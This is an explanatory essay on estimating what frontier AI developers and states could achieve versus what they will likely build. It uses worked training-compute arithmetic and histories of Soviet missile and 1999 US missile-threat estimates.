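# Estimating what frontier AI developers could achieve and what they are likely to build

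## The two kinds of estimate and how each is made

Forecasters of powerful technology usually start by asking either what an organisation could build by some date if it put all its resources into the attempt, or what it will probably build, given how it has behaved so far. Intelligence agencies have worked on both questions since the early Cold War, when the subject was Soviet weapons. Forecasters now ask them about frontier AI developers, the organisations that train AI models among the most capable of the day.

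An upper-bound estimate is the most an actor could achieve by a date if it chose to try and only its known constraints limited it. A likely estimate is what the actor will probably do by that date, given its past pace, aims, money and setbacks. A two-tier assessment gives both and labels them separately. The clearest official example is the 1999 US estimate of foreign missiles. In *The Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States*, Robert Walpole (2000), the officer who presented the estimate, told the Senate that analysts had examined both when a country could acquire an intercontinental missile and when it would likely do so.

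Sherman Kent of the CIA illustrated the difference in *Words of Estimative Probability*. A briefing officer points to a map of an unnamed country and reports a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which is an observation. He adds that the terrain would let the country easily lengthen the runway, which is true whether or not it ever does. He then says that sooner or later the country probably will. This last statement is about a choice, and Kent noted that the people who have to make it may not have decided yet.

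An upper bound applies to one actor with a given stock of resources and a deadline, whereas a physical limit applies to everyone, however much time or money they have. What an actor has already done sets only a lower bound on its capability. A country that has tested a short-range missile may be able to build a longer-range one, and a developer may be able to train a larger model than any it has published.

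### Building an upper bound

The assessor first has to specify what is being estimated and by what date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when an AI capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it spreads into widely used products, and when it has measurable effects on society. A researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are forecasting different stages.

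Next comes a list of inputs: power, chips, data, money, time, and whatever else the project needs. For each one the assessor works out how much of the finished thing it would allow if every other input were free. The smallest answer is the upper bound:

upper bound = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the output that input i alone would permit. The input with the smallest x is the binding constraint, and adding more of the others does not raise output until the actor relieves that constraint. Real inputs can partly substitute for one another (a developer short of chips can train for longer), so the assessor should first assume the actor makes the best substitutions available, then take the minimum.

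Iran's nuclear programme is a good example. According to a CIA case study of the 2007 US estimate on Iran, the programme's pace depended on the accumulation of fissile material, since weapon design was well-understood engineering. In that estimate, US agencies concluded that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003. This greatly changed their view of what Iran wanted, but not the date by which they thought it could have enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon, because the halt did not affect the accumulation of fissile material.

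In the last step, the assessor assumes that the actor decides to try and tries hard. To get the highest possible figure, the assessor assumes a crash programme, an all-out effort that puts speed ahead of cost and other aims. The calculation provides no evidence that the actor will decide to try.

An upper bound can still be too high if the assessor overlooks a constraint, and nobody may ever find out, because the actor was never going to try to reach it. If the assessor underrates the actor's stocks or skill, the bound will be too low, and the actor can publicly exceed it. Abbot Smith's *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* describes a US estimate of March 1953 that a Soviet thermonuclear test was possible by mid-1955. The test took place on 12 August 1953. Six days later, before analysts had confirmed the test, another estimate warned that one might come at any time.

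### Building a likely estimate

An estimate of what developers are likely to build usually starts from past data. Trend extrapolation projects a measured growth rate forward, assuming it continues. If a quantity stands at x₀ and grows by a factor g each year, the projection after t years is x₀ × gᵗ. Small differences in g compound quickly. Sarma and colleagues put the growth in training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) at roughly fourfold to sixfold a year for frontier models since 2010. Over two years, the lower rate gives a factor of 16 and the higher rate a factor of 36.

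Forecasters also extrapolate what models can do. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a running set of these results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its evaluators estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit an S-shaped curve to each model's successes and failures. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses the chosen success rate, often 50%. A two-hour horizon at 50% means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model may need only minutes.

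Extrapolation has done reasonably well in neighbouring fields such as chip-making, and it rests on data that others can check. But it assumes continuity, so, as Sarma and colleagues point out, it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. The assessor therefore adjusts the trend line for what is known about the actor's intentions, money and troubles. A trend fitted to past projects already includes ordinary delays, and subtracting them again would count them twice, so only unusual trouble justifies a correction for delay.

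GPT-5 is a good example of why intentions matter. It very likely took less training compute than its immediate predecessor, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, even though OpenAI had trained each earlier whole-numbered GPT model with around 100 times the compute of the one before. New methods had made post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines a model, far more productive. With them, OpenAI could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training, the initial stage of learning from huge amounts of data. Applying these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required experiments and time that OpenAI, under pressure from rivals, did not have. Yet Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. On those figures, OpenAI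 could have afforded a larger training run than before, even though it used a smaller one for its flagship model.

This is why estimates of what is likely tend to provoke more argument. Walpole reported that analysts were less certain, and disagreed more, about when countries would likely test a missile than about when they could, because the likely date depends on more variables. The 2007 Iran estimate likewise described a ten-year view as more suitable for capabilities than for intentions.

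### How the two fit together

Organisations do not build large missiles or AI models by accident. If trying is necessary, the two kinds of judgement combine in one line:

P(built by date T) = P(tries in time) × P(succeeds by T, given that it tries in time)

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a country starts a programme early enough, and a 60% chance that such a programme would succeed by a given date. The chance that the country succeeds by then is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%. A warning that used 60% as the forecast would be more than three times too high, though 60% might still be the right number for someone deciding how long a defence would take to prepare.

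A decision is "in time" only if it leaves long enough to finish the programme. If the fastest possible programme takes three years and the date is five years away, it must start by the end of year two. Starting today would leave two years to spare. The second factor is therefore an average over the possible starting dates, and it should rise if the assessor comes to think an early start is more likely.

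The factors are also not independent. Actors are more likely to try when they expect to succeed, so the success rate among those who try will usually be higher than it would be if actors were picked at random and told to try. "Tries" must also mean the same thing in both factors, because multiplying the chance of a modest programme by the success rate of a crash programme gives a probability that applies to neither.

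In the 2007 estimate on Iran, US analysts forecast when Iran could make enough uranium for a weapon without forecasting whether it would build one. They judged that Iran would be technically capable of making the uranium by late 2009 at the earliest, but that this was very unlikely. They thought it would probably reach that capability between 2010 and 2015. The State Department's intelligence bureau judged this unlikely before 2013 because of foreseeable technical and programme problems. The analysts stated outright that they did not know whether Iran intended to develop a weapon.

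### A worked example

An invented AI developer makes the arithmetic concrete. It owns 500,000 chips, each rated at 1e15 FLOP per second. FLOP are floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic in which analysts count training compute, and 1e15 is a 1 followed by 15 zeros. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so the developer achieves 40% of the rated speed. It trains for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. If every chip works on a single model:

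500,000 × 1e15 × 0.40 × 8.64e6 ≈ 1.7e27 FLOP

The developer would normally give the run only 15% of its chips, because the rest serve customers and run experiments. That comes to about 2.6e26 FLOP. Suppose also that its last big run, a year earlier, used 5e25 FLOP. Fivefold annual growth would then give 2.5e26 FLOP, which is close to the estimate from the usual share of chips.

| Quantity | How it arises | Training compute |
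|---|---|---|
| Hardware limit | All chips at full rated speed for 100 days | 4.3e27 FLOP |
| Upper-bound estimate | All chips at 40% utilisation | 1.7e27 FLOP |
| Likely estimate | 15% of the chips at 40% utilisation | 2.6e26 FLOP |
| Already observed | Last year's run | 5e25 FLOP |

The assumptions are within a realistic range but open to dispute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study of three companies, used a peak of 9.89e14 FLOP per second for a common training chip and utilisation of 15% to 35% for most training. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* uses 40% utilisation. At 15%, the invented developer's upper bound would fall to about 6.5e26 FLOP.

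Denain and Wu also found that final training runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Those shares cover all the models released in roughly a year and exclude the chips that serve customers, so 15% of a developer's total compute for a single run is a mid-range guess that could easily be off by a factor of two. Most of the remaining research compute went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A developer that stopped all of this work to free its chips for a single run would reach the upper bound in FLOP but might well get a worse model.

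If the developer has only enough power for 300,000 of the chips, power becomes the binding constraint. The upper bound drops to about 1.0e27, and buying more chips would not raise it. The likely estimate does not change, because it is based on 15% of the chips, or 75,000, and there is still enough power to run them all.

To turn the upper bound into a forecast, the assessor multiplies the two probabilities. If there is a 10% chance that the developer commits every chip in time, and a 70% chance that a run that large would then finish by the date, the chance of a 1.7e27 run is 7%.

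### Putting words to the numbers

Most official estimates are given in words, and Kent's essay is still the place to start on these. In March 1951 US intelligence described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had agreed the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

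Kent and a colleague responded with a table. Their first version assigned odds to eleven phrases, which was more precise than the evidence or the reader could support. The second had five grades: almost certain (93%, give or take 6), probable (75%, give or take 12), chances about even (50%, give or take 10), probably not (30%, give or take 10) and almost certainly not (7%, give or take 5). Kent kept "possible" outside the grades, for important matters on which analysts could give no odds, and forbade putting any adjective in front of it. The table never became official in his day, and Smith later said "probable" meant about 60 or 65%.

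The US and British governments now each have an official scale. The American one is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The British one, the probability yardstick, is in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA).

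| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance or odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | about 55–75% |
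| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

The British scale has gaps between its ranges, unlike the American scale, whose ranges meet at the edges. A 42% chance is a "realistic possibility" on the British scale but "unlikely" on the American one. The British phrase is also the kind of modified "possibility" that Kent wanted to abolish. Analysts may follow the scales less closely than either table suggests. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, an intelligence news site, wrote that analysts seldom consult the US scale and find it cumbersome.

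Both governments separate likelihood from confidence, which is how solid the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are. ODNI forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence. The 2007 Iran judgement about late 2009 combined the two, using "moderate confidence" and "very unlikely" together. Stated odds also make it possible to check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Of all the events a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% happen. One event is weak evidence of calibration, and Smith once tried to calculate how often US estimates had been right and found it impossible.

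Neither scale includes "could". Kent listed it as a synonym for "possible" but acknowledged in a note that it was also shorthand for "has the capability to", a meaning he called close but not identical. "The developer could train a 1.7e27 model" may mean that the chips suffice or that the writer cannot rule the run out, and neither meaning conveys the 7%. PHIA similarly warns against "might" because it implies a judgement without making clear what that judgement is. An analyst who wants to keep "could" can add a term from the scale, as in "the developer could train such a model, but is very unlikely to".

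## Soviet missiles, 1957 to 1972

The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. American analysts then had to estimate how many ICBMs it would deploy. They could follow the test flights but could not identify the factories, and the only launch site they could confirm was the test range. US forecasts were far too high for about four years, and the supposed Soviet lead became known as the missile gap. The forecasts were then too low for most of the next decade.

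The early forecasts come from national intelligence estimates, which the US intelligence agencies wrote jointly, putting their dissents in footnotes.

### The figure of 500

In 1958 the agencies estimated, without meaning it as a prediction, that the USSR could have 500 ICBMs in service some time in 1961, or in 1962 at the latest. According to their summary in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (1958), they expected the USSR to have its first ten, all prototypes, during 1959. They judged that it had the "technical and industrial capability" to build missiles and launch sites, organise supplies and train troops fast enough to have 100 ICBMs about a year after the first few entered service, and 500 after two or at most three years. In a footnote, they explained that they had picked the figures of 100 and 500 arbitrarily to give some measure of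 Soviet capacity, and that these did not represent probable requirements or stockpiles.

The figure of 500 missiles was therefore an estimate of what the USSR could do, though an odd one, because the estimators chose the size of the force and then worked out when the USSR could have it. The estimate did not give the most missiles the USSR could have by the end of 1962.

The figure of 500 was also easy to misread as a forecast, because in the same paragraph the estimators said they believed that Soviet planners intended to have a sizeable ICBM force as early as practicable. They admitted that they had no direct evidence of preparations to produce or deploy one. In *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, the president's son summarised a broader estimate from the same year for a White House colleague. He wrote that the Soviets "could have" 500 ICBMs in 1962, or possibly 1961, but did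 not mention that the number was arbitrary.

The figure of 500 ICBMs may not have been wholly arbitrary. The journalist Fred Kaplan traced its origin in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap. In the mid-1950s, Kaplan wrote, Air Force analysts assumed that the USSR wanted to attack a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 long-range bombers, and they interpreted the evidence accordingly. When US attachés counted 28 Bison bombers flying past at a Moscow air show in July 1955, the analysts supposed that about twice as many existed. CIA economists later studied the tail numbers and concluded that the factory was building Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. The bomber forecast collapsed, and according to Kaplan, Air Force Intelligence changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the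 500. If so, the estimate of how many missiles Soviet factories could make was based on an earlier guess about what Soviet leaders wanted.

### A crash programme or an orderly one

How soon the USSR could have a large missile force depended on how hard it was trying. In December 1957 the agencies thought its ICBM programme had extremely high priority and might already be on a "crash" basis. The best evidence against a crash programme was the pace of testing. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history by the CIA analysts Parkinson and Potter, describes a panel of outside experts that counted ten Soviet ICBM tests by November 1958 and expected 20 to 30 more by the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959, there had been only 15 more, and it concluded that the programme was proceeding at a "deliberate" pace.

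By 1960 the other agencies had come to share this view. In the State Department's later edition of *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, they described the testing as orderly, and even the Air Force agreed that this was not a crash programme. But the slower pace hardly reduced the forecasts. The same panel still thought the USSR could have as many as 400 to 500 missiles in service by late 1962.

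Meanwhile, the basis of the estimates had changed. In 1959 the Defense Secretary, Neil McElroy, had testified that the Soviets "could have" a three-to-one lead in missiles in the near future. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no gap, and explained that analysts now looked at what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing a week later by demanding to know why the standard had changed. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, replied that the new standard was only part of the explanation, because better evidence had also given analysts some understanding of Soviet decisions.

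Both men may have been right, but outsiders couldn't tell how much of the fall came from new evidence and how much from a change in what was being estimated. The agencies had replaced the number of missiles the Soviets could build with the number they probably would build, when they could have published both.

### Targets and factories in place of evidence

Dulles's testimony drew on the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), which forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961. The CIA had no direct intelligence on Soviet plans for the force, so it reasoned from two substitutes.

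The estimators worked partly from a list of American targets. They calculated how many missiles Soviet planners would need for a 90% chance of severely damaging bomber bases and other unprotected sites. For mid-1961, they estimated 225 missiles on launchers with the best plausible accuracy and reliability, and 470 with the worst. Adding naval bases and missile sites built to withstand attack raised the requirement to between 480 and 1,340. Accepting a 70% chance against this larger set of targets would halve the number of missiles, and accepting a 50% chance would cut it to a third.

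The calculation was so sensitive that almost any force could look like the one Soviet planners needed. An advance copy of the conclusions, in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, gives 400 to 500 missiles for much the same task that the full text puts at 225 to 470. The agencies had revised their view of the missile's performance between the two versions. Yet both versions forecast 140 to 200 missiles, so the target calculation cannot have had much influence on the forecast.

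The forecast matches the other substitute, an assumed production schedule. If one large assembly plant reached 15 missiles a month and construction crews reached nine launchers a month, the USSR would have 140 missiles on launchers by mid-1961, the bottom of the "probable" range. A second plant, starting six to nine months after the first, would raise this to 200, the top of the range.

The estimators assumed there would be no serious breakdowns or bottlenecks, although they acknowledged that such delays were usual. That assumption is reasonable for an upper bound but not for an estimate of what is likely. The range also left out the possibility that Soviet leaders would decide not to deploy this missile in large numbers.

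The argument with the Air Force was also about Soviet choices. Most agencies thought that the USSR wanted enough missiles to deter an attack, or to strike first if it believed one was coming. The Air Force thought the USSR wanted "decisive military superiority". It forecast 640 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1963, while the majority forecast 350 to 450. All the agencies agreed, in a footnote, that the USSR had the technical and industrial capability to build the larger force.

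### Fifty, two hundred or four

By August 1960 the agencies had re-examined all their evidence and still could not confidently identify an operational launch site. In the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* (1960), they conceded that the target calculations varied too much to be a reliable guide to Soviet goals. They drew up three illustrative programmes instead, and each agency picked the one it found most convincing. Bird and Bird report that the Army and Navy chose about 50 missiles for mid-1961, the Air Force about 200, and the CIA a number in between.

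Six months earlier the Army and Navy had leaned towards 140 and the Air Force had said 185. They had since moved in opposite directions on the same scant evidence. Analysts had checked about 95 suspected locations and confirmed only the test range. CIA analysts estimated from American experience that deploying 500 missiles might take up to half a million construction workers, who ought to have been hard to hide. The Army argued that such negative evidence deserved great weight, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to overestimates. The Air Force replied, in effect, that much of the country had not been photographed.

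The military services also had budgetary reasons to disagree. A large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one, and Bird and Bird observe that the most exaggerated figures came from the Air Force, the service likely to benefit. The Army and Navy were competing with it for the same defence budget, so their caution was also partly self-interested.

In the next full estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961), the majority now put the current force at 50 to 100 launchers. They relied mainly on their "sense of the tempo" of the programme and a judgement about how much they had probably missed. They thought the binding constraint was now building launch sites, which took 18 to 24 months, rather than producing missiles, because a single factory could already have supplied 125 to 200 missiles for operational use.

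Their direct evidence pointed to a much smaller force. They believed at least two to four sites were in operation, probably with four or six launchers each, or 8 to 24 in total. Most of the remainder was an allowance for sites nobody had found.

In the same document, the State Department's intelligence chief, Roger Hilsman, asked the agencies to start stating the largest force the USSR could have alongside the force it probably had. He said that leaving out the maximum did policymakers a disservice. The majority had told them that the USSR could build more missiles than it seemed to be building, but not how many more.

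Hilsman's own maximum was 200 launchers, which he derived from limits on site construction. Missile supply was ample, and the USSR could bring more than 100 launchers a year into service. But a force much above 200 would have required it to start building sites before the first flight test, or to reach a high rate of construction implausibly early. He added that 200 was definitely less likely than a force half that size. He thus separated what the USSR could build from what it was more likely to build, nearly forty years before US agencies published a two-tier assessment of this kind in 1999.

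However, his estimate of the likely force, 75 to 125 launchers, was less accurate than the majority's. Separating the two questions did not help him estimate what the Soviets were likely to build.

Better information settled the matter. In August 1960 a Corona reconnaissance satellite returned more usable photography of the USSR than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights combined, and later missions covered the suspected launch areas. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax. That September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers and said the force would not grow much in the following months.

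Even that figure was too high for mid-1961. Later analysis, which Parkinson and Potter compare with the forecasts, found four launchers at that time.

| Forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960, majority | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | about 50 | | 200 |
| August 1960, CIA | between 50 and 200 | | 400 |
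| August 1960, Air Force | about 200 | | 700 |
| June 1961, majority | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, State Department | 75–125 | 150–300 | 200–450 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| June 1961, Air Force | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| Actual number | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The lowest August 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was more than twelve times too high, and the highest was fifty times too high. Parkinson and Potter attribute this mainly to the agencies not knowing that the Soviets had decided to limit deployment of their first ICBM, the SS-6. It flew well, but it was huge, needed elaborate support facilities, and used super-cold fuel that crews could not leave in the missile for long. Its successor, the SS-7, was smaller and used storable fuel. The analysts saw SS-6 tests continuing and inferred that a large deployment would follow.

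The 1958 statement may still have been right, because the USSR might have been able to field 500 ICBMs by 1962 if it had tried, which it did not. The later forecasts can't be defended on the same grounds, because they predicted the USSR's probable strength.

### Wohlstetter's 51 predictions

The missile gap left many people convinced that the United States always overestimated the Soviet Union. Critics of US arms policy, including the scientists Herbert York and Jerome Wiesner, built a theory of the arms race on this idea. They argued that planners who are unsure what the other side will do assume the worst and build enough weapons to meet it. The other side does the same, and both race against threats they have partly imagined.

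Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had worked at RAND, checked the factual part of this in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He went through the Defense Secretary's annual statements to Congress from 1962 to 1972 and collected every long-term prediction of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that he could check by mid-1972. He found 51, made between 1962 and 1971, each with a low and a high figure, and compared them with official US counts made after the weapons were in place.

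He preferred these statements to the intelligence estimates because the Secretary gave precise numbers and used them directly to justify weapons programmes. The Secretary had also said that the top of his range exceeded the highest figure in the national estimates. Any inflation from worst-case thinking should therefore have appeared in his statements.

The low figure never exceeded the actual number. The midpoint exceeded it twice in 51 cases, and the high figure nine times. Wohlstetter also averaged the ratio of the predicted number to the actual one, so that 1.00 would mean a perfect average:

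| Weapon | Predictions | Low | Midpoint | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

These ratios make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because many of the weapons already existed or were under construction when the forecasters made their predictions. Wohlstetter therefore roughly compared the expected and actual additions to the missile forces. At the midpoint, the Secretary had predicted a third of the actual growth in ICBMs and about half of the growth in submarine-launched missiles.

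In February 1962 the Secretary forecast that the USSR would have 350 to 650 ICBMs by mid-1967. It had about 570 by then, which made this one of the better predictions. As the build-up continued, officials kept expecting it to slow. In a January 1968 statement, the Secretary reported that the force had grown from 340 launchers to 720 in a single year, but still suggested, wrongly, that the Soviets would ease off.

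Wohlstetter thought that embarrassment over the missile gap had encouraged forecasters to underestimate Soviet forces. He also blamed an assumption about Soviet aims. Many American strategists believed that a force able to destroy a few cities was enough to deter an attack, and they assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. In 1960 the Air Force had inflated its forecasts by assuming that Soviet leaders planned to achieve decisive superiority.

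The 51 results are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because officials made the predictions in annual statements about a single Soviet build-up, and one mistaken belief could spoil dozens of them. They test only part of the critics' argument. The critics also held that planners designed American forces to meet a threat even greater than the one they expected, and comparing forecasts with Soviet deployments cannot show whether they did. Wohlstetter's second article, *Rivals, but No "Race"*, argued that overestimates need not lead to overreaction, because a government that expects a large threat may decide that matching it is not worth the cost. *Foreign Policy* published both articles, along with comments on the first by Paul Nitze, by Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, and by Joseph Alsop, a columnist who had promoted the missile gap.

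Much of the disagreement results from the choice of dates. Wohlstetter's first prediction is from February 1962, five months after the agencies had corrected their missile gap estimates. If he had started two years earlier, he would have included a forecast of 350 to 450 Soviet ICBMs for mid-1963, when the actual number was 91. Forecasts of the bomber force also went from too high to too low. In 1957 most of the agencies expected the USSR to have 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers in 1960. By February 1960 they estimated that it had about 135 heavy bombers. Through the 1960s, the Secretary kept predicting that the bomber force would shrink faster than it did.

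Even within the missile gap years, whether the agencies' estimates were too high or too low depended on the weapon. Wohlstetter pointed out that they expected too many ICBMs but far too few of the shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe. For 1963 the two errors roughly cancelled out. Americans had assumed that the USSR would give priority to weapons that could reach America, but it was first building weapons that could reach its neighbours.

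The record therefore disproves the claim that the United States always overestimated, but it does not show that it always underestimated. Wohlstetter himself thought officials sometimes guessed high, sometimes low and sometimes got it right.

### When the top of a range is an upper bound

The high ends of the forecasts in Wohlstetter's sample reflected the most that officials thought Soviet leaders were likely to choose to build, and had little to do with how much Soviet industry could produce. The USSR exceeded them 42 times out of 51. In April 1965 the Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, said there was no indication that Soviet leaders wanted a strategic nuclear force as large as America's. If that was wrong, both ends of the range were likely to be wrong.

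The short-term forecasts that Wohlstetter left out of his main count were much more accurate. They were essentially limited to launchers that the USSR had already started building. By then, US intelligence could see the construction and knew that an ICBM launcher took about a year and a half to finish and a submarine-based one about two and a half years. At the midpoint, these forecasts averaged 3% too low for ICBMs and 2% too high for submarine-launched missiles. If satellites have found every launcher finished or under construction, their total is an upper bound for any date closer than the construction time, because nothing started later can be ready by then.

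To set an upper bound further ahead, the assessor needs a maximum rate of construction. In 1961, Hilsman thought that the USSR could be adding about 200 launchers a year by early 1962. If an analyst had applied that rate in mid-1965, when the USSR had roughly 200 launchers, the upper bound for mid-1967 would have been 600, just above the actual 570. The bound for October 1967 would have been about 650, but the USSR had 720 by then. The rate was out of date because Hilsman had worked it out for the SS-6, which needed railway spurs and heavy ground equipment. Later missiles such as the SS-7 needed far less support.

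## The 1999 US estimate of foreign missiles

In the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed, American analysts tried to judge whether North Korea, Iran or Iraq would ever have even one missile that could reach the United States. Many Republicans in Congress wanted a national missile defence soon, but the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited what the country could build. In 1995 the intelligence agencies estimated which missiles foreign countries were likely to develop. An outside commission estimated the most those countries could develop in 1998, and the agencies estimated both in 1999.

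### A flat no, then a five-year clock

The CIA's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995) judged that within 15 years no country outside the declared nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to threaten Canada or the 48 contiguous states. It considered motives and money as well as engineering. It estimated that India, Israel and Japan could each build an ICBM in as few as five years but were unlikely to make the investment.

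In the full text, which the CIA released with redactions in 2024, the estimators sometimes gave a second, "most aggressive, but reasonable" pace beside the most likely one. Their main judgement was still that North Korea would not have an operational missile with a range of 8,000 to 10,000 km by 2010, but they allowed that it might if its programme was more aggressive than they thought likely and advanced faster than they thought possible. This was a strange upper bound, since an upper bound is supposed to mark the limit of what is possible.

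In GAO's *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996), Congress's auditors said the earlier estimate had overstated the certainty of its conclusion, given the caveats and intelligence gaps elsewhere in the document. But a review panel under Robert Gates, a former CIA director, accepted the conclusion. Joseph Cirincione (2000), a proliferation specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Senate that the panel thought the case was even stronger than the agencies had made it.

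Congress then set up a nine-member commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary. In the Rumsfeld Commission's *Executive Summary of the Report* (1998), the members unanimously concluded that the new missile powers could have a weapon able to reach American territory "within about five years of a decision" to get one, or ten years in Iraq's case. They warned that the US government might not know about the decision for several of those years.

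The commissioners had tried to measure how much a programme still had to do before a first long-range flight, rather than how far it had come, as was usual. They looked at inputs, such as the foreign technology a country was buying and how urgently it was building facilities, and they deliberately went beyond the hard evidence. They defended this by pointing out that assessments limited to what was known had lagged behind the real programmes by two to eight years.

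Richard Garwin, a physicist, was nominated to the commission by the Democratic leadership. In *What we did*, Garwin (1998) wrote that the members had judged what these countries could do if they gave their missile programmes high enough priority, funded them fully and made good use of foreign help. Those conditions come close to a crash programme. He wrote that the members never said a threat would emerge in five years.

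The commission's finding therefore gave a length of time without a starting date. But the commissioners also wrote that North Korea and Iran each placed a high priority on threatening American territory and were already pursuing the means to do it. Together, the two statements suggest a date of about 2003.

On 31 August 1998, less than seven weeks after the commission reported, North Korea launched a rocket called the Taepo Dong-1. American analysts had been following it for years as a two-stage, medium-range missile, but it turned out to have a third stage and carry a small satellite. The third stage failed, but the flight showed that North Korea had mastered some of the main techniques needed for an ICBM.

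In their next full estimate, the agencies decided to assess both what countries could do and what they were likely to do. Walpole, who oversaw the estimate, told the Senate in 2000 that earlier intelligence reports had concentrated on the most likely scenarios and the Rumsfeld Commission only on what a country could do, and that an honest and thorough analysis needed both. He was more candid in a 2002 hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *CIA National Intelligence Estimate of Foreign Missile Developments* (2003). He said that the third stage had surprised his analysts and that he did not want another surprise. He also thought it would be wrong to publish only the "could" judgements, because readers would take them for the agencies' best estimates.

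### How the agencies built the two tiers

The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates estimates across the intelligence agencies, published a public summary of the estimate, *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999). The council said its projections rested on limited information and engineering judgement. It asked missile contractors what designs a country like North Korea might attempt with the parts it had, and asked outside experts on politics and economics to imagine conditions in which a country might sell an ICBM. The contractors' exercise looks like a direct response to North Korea's 1998 launch, when analysts had known about the rocket's first two stages but had not thought of a third.

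Walpole explained how the tiers were related when he presented the next major estimate to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs in 2002. Analysts first considered a country's technical skill, its resources and, in many cases, continuing foreign help to estimate the earliest date it could test a given missile. To get the likely date, they then added the delays that technical, political or economic problems might cause.

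Analysts who start from the fastest schedule have to think of each setback and add it, unlike forecasters who extrapolate a trend. If they forget any, their likely date will be too early. Walpole also said that his analysts tended to think in terms of success, since an estimate that predicted many failures would suggest there was no threat. That habit also makes the likely date earlier.

He stressed at the same hearing that countries were "much less likely" to test by the "could" dates than by the "likely" ones. A country cannot be more likely to have tested by 2005 than by 2010, so the informative word is "much", and the agencies put no figure on it.

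For both tiers, the council assumed that no significant political or economic change would occur before 2015, and in particular that relations with the United States would not shift enough to alter what these countries wanted. It recognized that this was a large assumption, noting that 15 years earlier the Soviet Union had been a rival superpower and Iraq had shared interests with Washington. It expected to account for any changes in later annual reports.

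The assumption weakened the likely tier most, because it excluded many of the reasons governments might change course. Cirincione pointed out that it failed eight days after the council released its summary on 9 September 1999. On 17 September the US government announced that it would ease sanctions on North Korea, which had pledged to stop testing long-range missiles.

Intentions also affected which countries the "could" tier covered, because the agencies gave upper bounds only for countries they already worried about. Japan had a space rocket, and India had one that it could have flown like an ICBM. Walpole told the senators in 2002 that the agencies left both countries out because neither was hostile.

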